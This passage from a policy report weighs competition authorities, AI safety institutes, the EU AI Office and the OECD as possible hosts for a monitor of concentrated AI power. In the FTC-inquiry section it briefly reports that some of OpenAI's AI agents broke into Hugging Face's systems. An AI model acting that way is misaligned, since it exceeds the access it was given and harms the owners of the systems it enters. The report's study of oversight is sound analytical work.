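The British map covers about thirty times as many deals as the American study but gives much less detail about each. Counting deals, like Cen and colleagues' supply-chain map, also gives a small investment the same weight as a multibillion-dollar alliance. A monitor would want coverage as broad as the CMA's to find the important relationships, and powers like the FTC's to examine them.

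### The Microsoft–OpenAI review

The CMA had legal powers to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under its merger rules. It invited comments on the partnership in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. British law distinguishes three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, control in practice, and ownership of a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a merger, even if no one buys the whole company.

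In March 2025, after fifteen months, the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the CMA found that it had not since gained control in practice. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 change, normally four months after it became public, had long passed. The official in charge said that the decision was not a clean bill of health. The CMA had also closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection AI. FTC staff list these inquiries among the foreign investigations of such deals.

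The case illustrates the difference between merger control and monitoring. The CMA established that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy for more than five years. Under merger law this was a reason to end the inquiry, because the level of control had not changed. A monitor would have reported that influence as a main finding.

### Studies in other countries

France, Japan, South Korea and India have also studied competition in AI. None of their studies measures concentration every year, but several contain something a monitor could use.

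| Country | Study | Useful feature |
|---|---|---|
| France | Opinion on generative AI, June 2024 | Calls for more information about large technology companies' minority stakes |
| South Korea | Report on generative AI, December 2024 | Treats infrastructure, models and applications separately |
| Japan | Report on generative AI, version 1.0, June 2025 | Allows for later versions as the market changes |
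| India | Market study of AI, October 2025 | Surveys start-ups and suggests that firms audit their own AI systems |
| France | Inquiry into chatbots, opened January 2026 | Covers advertising and shopping through chatbots |

### How far a competition mandate reaches

Competition law deals with harm to markets. In the United States, it forbids unfair methods of competition, as well as mergers that may substantially lessen competition. In Britain, the CMA has a general duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Competition authorities therefore consider political power only indirectly, for example if a dominant company uses lobbyists to keep rivals out.

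A competition authority might not object if one company won a fair tender to supply AI to every police force in a country, with a good product at a low price. Taxpayers would benefit, and the losing bidders could try again in five years. But a single company would then run software that helps decide whom the police stop.

Section 6(b) is broader than the rest of competition law, since it lets the FTC ask about a company's "conduct" and "practices" without alleging an offence. The FTC has studied political influence before. In 1928 the Senate directed it to investigate the electricity and gas companies, and over the next seven years it documented their tangled ownership and their campaign to influence newspapers, schools and universities. Congress drew on this work when it passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest holding companies. The FTC could therefore ask AI companies about their lobbying,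 their grants to researchers and their sales to security agencies. These subjects are well outside its usual work, so it would probably want a clear instruction from Congress first.

Even then, a monitor at the FTC would learn about governments' use of AI only from their suppliers. A supplier could report how many police forces had bought its product, but it might not know how they used it, and secrecy law could prevent it from answering about intelligence agencies. The answers would not cover systems that a government builds for itself.

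### Turning a study into a series

The FTC already publishes a yearly concentration figure for one industry, ethanol production. Congress requires it to analyse that market every year using the HHI. The FTC's *2025 Ethanol Report* combines data from the US Energy Information Administration with information from companies in the industry. Congress could impose the same duty for AI chips, computing capacity and models. The FTC would then need no new vote to repeat the study, and skipping a year would break the law.

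The ethanol law also requires the FTC to consider marketing arrangements, so several producers that sell through one company can count as a single seller. A similar rule would matter for AI. The HHI for computing capacity by owner is roughly 1,300 on the figures given earlier, with Google at about 26 percent and Amazon at about 13. If the FTC treated these two as one bloc because both have invested in Anthropic, the HHI would rise by 2 × 26 × 13, or 676, to almost 2,000. That is above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, even though ownership of the chips had not changed. Google and Amazon compete hard for cloud customers, so this grouping would be misleading for most purposes. But the FTC would have to decide how to treat such ties before the first edition and apply the same rules every year.

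It would also have to decide how many companies to ask. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. Asking nine would cover the main owners of computing power, but far fewer than the 36 developers in Cen and colleagues' map. Congress could exempt the series from this clearance, which would also give the White House one less way to delay it.

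The FTC has used Section 6(b) for regular data collection before. It gathered quarterly financial reports from companies until 1982, when the Census Bureau took over the series, and it has used the power to study the tobacco industry for decades. The line-of-business programme of the 1970s was less successful. It required large manufacturers to report separate results for each product line, and companies fought it in court. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from publishing any line-of-business data that would identify a firm and restricted the programme's data to statistical uses. The FTC stopped collecting the data a few years later.

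A monitor would need the opposite rule. The law that created the series would have to list the facts the FTC must publish by company name, such as the number of AI chips each company owns and the size of its largest investments in developers. Everything else could stay confidential. Companies would object that rivals could use the figures. That objection is reasonable for prices or chip designs but weaker for yearly totals, particularly since some of these companies already announce their largest deals to impress investors.

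Britain also has the start of a series, since the CMA published reports on the state of competition across the UK economy in 2020, 2022 and 2024. But these draw largely on existing business data. The CMA would need either a new market study every year or new legislation to compel new answers from AI companies annually. A 2024 law on digital markets lets it make continuing demands of firms that it designates as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, but the law's purpose is to regulate those firms, and many AI developers fall outside it.

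### The removals of 2025

In January 2025 the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. He was less than halfway through a five-year term. The government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. At the time the CMA was investigating the market for cloud services, in which Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers.

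The investigation suggests that the CMA kept some independence, since an independent group of panel members decides such cases, rather than the chair. In July 2025 the group found that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the CMA consider whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft under the digital markets law, but it had to leave that decision to the CMA under its new chair. The Microsoft–OpenAI decision came only six weeks after Bokkerink left. Nothing public suggests that his departure affected it, but readers would have similar doubts about every reassuring finding from a monitor with such a host.

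The American removals went further. The FTC typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these in his letters to the two commissioners, but wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued, but Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work.

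A district court ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about another FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that her dismissal was lawful, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Court overruled the 1935 decision and held that FTC commissioners' protection against removal violated the constitutional separation of powers. The ruling allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

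This removes one defence that a monitor could have had. Congress can still fix a publication date, but it can no longer stop a president from dismissing the commissioners who approve the orders and the report. The president dismissed the BLS commissioner in August 2025 after the bureau published an unwelcome statistic. At the FTC, a president could intervene earlier, by replacing the commissioners while they were still deciding what to ask.

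### The FTC inquiry of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over harm to consumers and possible unfair or deceptive practices. Reports differ on when the investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it began in the summer of 2026, while NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, relaying Reuters, says it predated OpenAI's disclosure that some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the investigation does not focus on the partnerships covered in the earlier study.

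The inquiry might produce little that a monitor could publish. The FTC reportedly plans to seek testimony from executives, which section 6(b) does not provide for, so it would have to use its powers to investigate suspected violations. It normally keeps such investigations private until it brings a case, so the companies could hand over a great deal of information about their models without the public learning any of it.

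The inquiry also extends to METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, which is more worrying for a monitor. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, expected demands for information within weeks. The FTC may have a good reason, since an evaluator could hold evidence about the risks of the companies' models. But a small research group has to pay lawyers whatever the reason, and people who spoke to it in confidence may wonder who will read what they said. METR might be able to contest a demand, because the FTC's powers over corporations generally cover only those that operate for their own profit or that of their members. Any monitor outside government would have to plan for similar demands.

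Outsiders cannot easily tell why the FTC opened the inquiry. According to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Trump had called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" earlier that month, so investigating those dangers could be a sign that the FTC still acts on its own judgement. The inquiry could also be a way to pressure companies that have disagreed with the administration, as Anthropic has. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FTC can no longer point to its commissioners' secure tenure as evidence of its independence.

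### Why the power to compel still matters

The best argument for a competition authority is that it can compel companies to hand over more data than any other candidate can. Most of the others could only ask for data, buy commercial estimates or count data centres from satellite images. None of those methods would have revealed that a cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership, or that a developer could not release a model before offering it on its investor's cloud. As AI companies sign more private contracts with one another, a monitor without the power to compel data would miss more of the important information.

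Congress could also separate collection from publication. The FTC would send out the same questions every year, and the law would require it to pass the answers that can be made public to a monitor outside the agency, which would calculate the measures and explain them. Commissioners could still ask weak questions, unless the law also fixed them, or enforce the orders half-heartedly. But a president who wanted to suppress a finding would then face a second institution whose director he could not dismiss.

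The ethanol series is somewhat encouraging because it shows that a legal duty can keep a series going even in a depleted Commission. The FTC approved the 2025 report by two votes to none, after the removal of both Democratic commissioners. But there was no reason to stop that report, since it embarrassed no one by concluding, as in earlier years, that producers were unlikely to be able to set prices nationwide.

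## AI safety institutes: the British and American bodies

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study whether a model could help someone hack a bank or make a weapon, and whether its developers can keep it under control. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. Of all the candidates to host a monitor, they work closest to the technology. They employ people who can judge how capable an unreleased model is, whereas a competition authority can read a developer's contracts but has few such experts. Developers let the institutes test some models before release, but the institutes depend on companies' consent for this testing, and they answer to governments that a monitor would have to watch.

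### The two bodies in late 2026

The British body, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers could close or merge it without a vote. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders included people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

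The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. It began under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

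The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

### What the new names changed

Britain was the first of the two countries to drop "safety" from its institute's name. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* says a new criminal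 misuse team in the institute would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. Sims also reports a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which may be true of its tests for dangerous capabilities. But a monitor hosted there would be more affected, because whether officials use AI to watch or silence their critics is partly a matter of free speech, and because the institute's new partners include the ministries the monitor would most need to question.

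The American change went further. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the original institute was meant to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together on responsible development. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce described as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. Its tasks now included evaluating foreign models and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

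In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order at length. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

One of those tasks is close to a monitor's. The centre must assess international competition in AI and the adoption of foreign systems, and slides NIST (2026) presented in March include tracking competition between the United States and China. But the centre must also ensure American dominance of international standards and encourage the use of American AI. If the American share of AI computing capacity rose from 75 percent, as Epoch AI estimates, to 85 percent, a monitor would report greater concentration, while the centre would have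 reason to report a success.

### Access by consent

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. The American centre reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under its first director, who left in February 2025, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* notes that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to fit the Commerce Department's directives, so the terms of access can change with a minister's priorities.

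The British institute also relies on goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House interfered by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model.

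The account of the request comes from Politico, which cited that official and one other person. Reuters got no immediate reply from the White House or the companies (*White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main consequence, telling a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. De Zoete said the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

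The British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. A monitor would treat that restriction as a finding, and would want to name the organisations, say who chose them and record how long they alone had the model. The institute could do none of those three things because it lacked access.

Dependence on goodwill could also affect what an institute publishes about the models it does receive. A company that disliked a report could deliver its next model a week before release instead of a month, and blame a busy schedule. Nothing public suggests that either body has softened a finding to avoid this, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

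### What a model can do, and who controls it

The institutes mostly measure what AI models can do. A tester might give a model a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes without help. In July 2026, the British institute warned that tests with a small computing budget may understate a model's cyber skills (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Two institutes could therefore publish different results for the same model because one had a larger computing budget.

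A monitor could use some capability results as they stand. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download and run, are about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Cyber capabilities are therefore spreading beyond the leading companies somewhat faster than before.

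An institute with early access could improve that figure. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models catch up 4 to 7 months after the release, the developer leads people who rely on open models by 7 to 10 months. A public benchmark measures only the period after release. An institute may know roughly when the developer had a working model, but a testing agreement might not let it publish the date.

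Of the British institute's research, its work on persuasion is the most closely related to political power. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, the institute's researchers and their academic partners had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

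Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual had much less effect. The same training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, so a campaign would not necessarily need a large company's help. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

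In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the institute and the University of Oxford, reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important evidence because participants can move a slider on a questionnaire to be polite, but are less likely to give away money for that reason.

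These experiments show that AI can change minds and raise money, but not who is in a position to use it on a whole electorate. Two parties could rent the same model, and one could have a thousand conversations with voters while the other has ten million because its main donor owns a messaging service. Every test of the model would give the same result for both parties. A monitor would need to know how many conversations each party had, who owns the service, what instructions each party gave the model, and any election rules that apply. The institute has no legal power to make a party or a messaging company provide this information.

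The same limit applies to state power. A test might show that a model can reliably identify people from poor camera footage, but not whether the police need a warrant to use it, how many officers can search the results, or whether a court can order them to stop.

### A tester that belongs to a customer

The governments that own these institutes also promote AI and buy it. When Britain renamed its institute, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could transform public services, according to Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The October 2026 package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) funded both AI security and measures to increase AI use in business and public services.

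techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. The initiative's budget is separate from the institute's, but the government, which employs the institute's testers, would still have something to lose if relations with either company soured.

According to NIST, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. This may well lead to better purchases, but a monitor at the centre would have to report on how much the government depends on its largest AI suppliers while colleagues there were helping to choose those suppliers.

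Political control of the centre has also tightened. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, so their account is hard to check. Some observers think closer ties to the President could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear the White House could alter or mute its findings.

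The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The recent model assessments that NIST has highlighted cover two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A monitor that regularly published on foreign companies but said little about domestic ones would be worse than no monitor, because readers might take its silence to mean that it had found no problems.

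A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, may decide what happens next. The group, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy. A monitor, by contrast, needs to publish by default.

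### The EU AI Office can demand answers

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can investigate developers without their consent. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, including through access to the source code. If a developer refuses or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

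| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science ministry | NIST, Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Own statute | No | No | Enforces the AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Can compel |
| Fine for refusal | None | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

A monitor would want some of the information. Developers of the most capable models must document how much computing power they used in training. The Commission can consider how widely people use a model when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models it classifies as posing a systemic risk. A monitor could use that list to build a small public register of each model's developer,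 owners and number of European users.

But the AI Office can demand information only to check whether a developer complies with the Act. It could not require Google to disclose its shares in other developers simply to help measure power. It must also protect trade secrets, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's duties largely apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. After only four months, nobody knows how firmly the office will use its powers against a large American company, particularly if the American government threatens to retaliate over trade.

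### The international network

The institutes cooperate through a network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its main practical work is making test results comparable, which members do by running the same tests on the same models and investigating why their results differ.

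The network publishes jointly, and its early exercises examined how well tests work in different languages and how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The British and American institutes also published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. These reports cover methods and capabilities, not who owns or controls AI.

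Such a network could help a monitor agree on common definitions, for example of when a model counts as "released". It would be a weak host, because it has no legal status and its members are government bodies. The White House's request of September 2026 also suggests that the members are less independent of one another than they look. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could restrict what its partners' institutes see.

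### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn far more than one who receives a finished model for two weeks. Evaluators who could attend meetings and inspect internal systems might see which model the company's own researchers use, who can switch off its safeguards, and how much computing power each project gets.

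Later that month, several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord with similar promises. They are to commission independent outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on unauthorised access to systems. A company that commissions an assessment normally chooses and pays the assessor, and under the accord the report goes to the company's board and need not be published.

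Associated Press reported that, as of November, Anthropic and OpenAI could still limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, and that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders.

Embedded evaluators could become a good source for a monitor if their terms changed. Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the evaluators, so no company employs its own examiner. The contract could run for a fixed period and list facts the evaluator may publish without permission, such as when staff began using a new model and how many outside organisations have early access. Evaluators would also need money for lawyers, as the FTC's inquiry into METR suggests. Without such terms, a company could end the arrangement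 as soon as an evaluator reported something embarrassing.

### Skill and secrecy

Few people can judge whether a secret model is a real advance, and many of them already work for the companies. The institutes have recruited some of the others. They can also handle trade secrets and classified information, which a university or charity usually cannot. The American centre can draw on NIST's much longer record as well. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, describes NIST as a trusted and impartial leader on technical standards for over a century.

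The institutes might therefore be more useful for checking a monitor's claims than for hosting it. A monitor based elsewhere could draft a statement, for example that a developer kept its best model to itself for five months, and ask an institute whether this is right to within a month. The institute could answer yes or no without handing over any documents. Answering would still require the developer's permission or a new law. An institute under political pressure could also decline to answer, though the refusal would be visible if the monitor published its questions.

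A prime minister has also acted on what the British institute wrote. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The letter also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and asked the institute to prepare international standards for discussion by the G20 countries.

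Few other candidates could expect such a quick response. But the letter became public because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows, and its warning supported a policy he wanted to announce. The institute has no comparable record of publishing findings about the British government's own use of AI, and its directors would need the same ministers' backing to start.

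## The OECD AI Policy Observatory

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body where 38 mostly rich democracies compare policies and agree on standards. Its AI Policy Observatory, launched in 2020, publishes data on AI policy from almost 70 countries. No single minister could close the Observatory, whereas a British minister could close the AI Security Institute. Governments also already rely on OECD figures on growth, tax and schools. But the governments that a monitor would have to measure own and fund the OECD. The World Bank had the same problem with its Doing Business ranking, and its staff altered the scores of two countries that mattered to the Bank.

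### Four products

The Observatory grew out of the OECD AI Principles, which members adopted in May 2019. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group founded in 2020. According to the OECD, the partnership then had 44 member countries: the OECD's 38 members, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Through the partnership, these eight non-OECD countries take part in the AI work but have no vote on the OECD's budget.

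The oldest product is a database of AI policies, now called the Policy Navigator. In March 2025 it held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, according to the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). Official contact points in each country update it together with the OECD's experts. A monitor could use it to find out which countries regulate police use of facial recognition, and when one of them repeals its law. But the database holds what governments announce, so it would not include a secret order that put a president in personal command of a surveillance system.

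The second product, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses software to find news reports of harm from AI. It groups articles about the same event, and the OECD sorts the events by sector, country, people affected and severity. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper from February 2026, divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall because journalists have moved on to another, and a country that jails reporters will seem to have few incidents. The collection could still give a monitor of power concentration leads, particularly if the OECD also sorted it by the company or agency responsible.

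The work on computing power comes closer to measuring concentration. In 2023 the OECD warned in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its own AI computing capacity. Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025) responded with a method that uses public information, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. They list the largest providers' "cloud regions" (places where a provider runs a group of data centres), check which regions offer AI chips, and count them by country.

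The United States and China host nearly half of all the regions equipped for AI, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*. Epoch AI estimates that the same two countries have about 85 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the gap probably comes from counting regions, since one with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands. The count also leaves out computing power that companies keep for themselves.

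The location of a cloud region is also weak evidence of who controls it. A country with three cloud regions, all run by American companies, would seem well supplied, although its government could not stop those companies from withdrawing. The OECD's count starts from the providers, so it could sort the same data by owner with little extra work. This would show how many companies each country depends on and how many of them answer to a foreign government.

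The fourth product is a collection of reports by AI companies about themselves. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to report on the code's 11 actions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

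The first round produced 25 reports. Most described risk management in general terms and gave few numbers, according to an analysis by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Some covered a single model and others a whole company, which made them hard to compare. The OECD has since revised the questions, and its next review will draw on reports submitted by September 1, 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

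The OECD can name the companies, unlike the FTC in its study of AI partnerships. It publishes every answer in full, but reporting is voluntary and does not prove that a company follows the code. The questions are about managing risk, so the answers reveal little about power. The OECD could add a few questions about power, such as how many AI chips a company owns or rents, who its largest investors are, and how long its staff used its best model before outsiders could. Companies could refuse to answer, but readers would see which questions they left blank and how their rivals answered.

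### Consensus and money

A council with a representative from every member country governs the OECD and appoints its secretary-general for five years. Under the founding convention, the council normally decides by mutual agreement, and a country can block a decision by objecting but not by abstaining. Any member, whether the United States, Hungary or Costa Rica, could therefore prevent the OECD from creating a monitor.

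Member governments also influence what the OECD publishes. Its committees, which consist of government officials, usually have to approve their reports before publication. Other documents are published under the secretary-general's responsibility and do not necessarily reflect members' views. A monitor would need to publish under the secretary-general's responsibility, and the decision creating it would have to specify this. Members would then have to agree only once, at the start, rather than before every finding.

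The OECD has two budgets. All members pay for Part I, which came to €229.9 million in 2024. They split part of the cost equally and the rest according to the size of their economies. Part II, which came to €122.1 million, covers programmes that interest only some members, and those members share the cost. PISA, the OECD's international school tests, is funded this way. A monitor could be too, and a reluctant government would not have to pay for it, provided that government did not object to the monitor's existence.

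The United States paid 18.3 percent of Part I in 2023, more than Japan and Germany combined, according to the OECD's *Member countries' budget contributions*. At that rate, its 2024 contribution would be about €42 million, or 12 percent of the two budgets together. Losing that money would be painful, but other members could make up the difference. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no comparable group of funders to turn to, since almost all its money comes from one government.

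The OECD also receives voluntary grants on top of these budgets. In 2019 they were worth about half as much as the budget, and most came from public bodies in member countries, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019). A private charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supports the Observatory's incidents monitor, according to the monitor's *Overview and methodology*. Such grants are suitable for a trial, but a permanent monitor would be safer with funding from the Part I budget.

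American support has become less certain. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to end funding for the OECD, mainly because of its work on a global minimum tax and taxes on digital services (Financial News, 2025). In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The OECD was not one of them, but a country can remain a member without paying. The Center for Global Development calculates that American funding commitments to the ten largest international recipients other than NATO fell from $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025.

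The minimum tax is also evidence that pressure from the United States, the OECD's largest funder, can change the outcome of OECD-led work. After the United States threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax to its companies, the governments negotiating at the OECD agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from the tax's main provisions. Concessions are normal in tax negotiations, and nobody altered a statistic. But a monitor that named American companies and agencies every year would irritate the same government, and its budget would come up for agreement every two years.

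### Peer review

In a peer review, member countries examine one another's policies against an agreed standard. The OECD's secretariat, its permanent staff, sends the country under review a questionnaire. Officials from two other members then visit, usually with secretariat staff, and interview ministries, courts, companies and critics. The full committee questions the country's representatives, adopts a report with recommendations and later checks whether the country has followed them.

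A country under review can soften some OECD reports more than others. The OECD's economic surveys need the agreement of the whole committee, including the country concerned. The Working Group on Bribery examines how countries enforce the ban on bribing foreign officials, and the country under review can comment on its report but cannot block it.

The Working Group has criticised a powerful member on a matter of national security. In December 2006 the British government stopped a criminal inquiry into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia. The Working Group objected publicly, sent examiners back to Britain and published a highly critical report in 2008. The pressure led to a better law, the Bribery Act, which Parliament passed in 2010, but the Saudi inquiry never resumed.

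A review of how governments use AI could follow the same steps. The questionnaire would ask which police forces and intelligence agencies use AI to identify or track people, which companies supply them, who can order a search, and which court or parliamentary committee can stop it. The examiners would put the same questions to judges, auditors, journalists, and lawyers representing people the police wrongly identified. The examiners would need a more precise standard than the AI Principles, which call for respect for the rule of law and human rights but do not specify, for example, when the police need a warrant.

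Peer reviews would reach the part of AI power that competition authorities can hardly see, but they would be slow. If the committee reviewed two countries every three months, it would need almost five years to cover all 38 members. Examiners may also go easy on a country that will examine theirs next, and many members share intelligence and buy from the same suppliers. The reviews could supply detail every few years, but the monitor would still need yearly figures from elsewhere.

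### Countries outside the OECD

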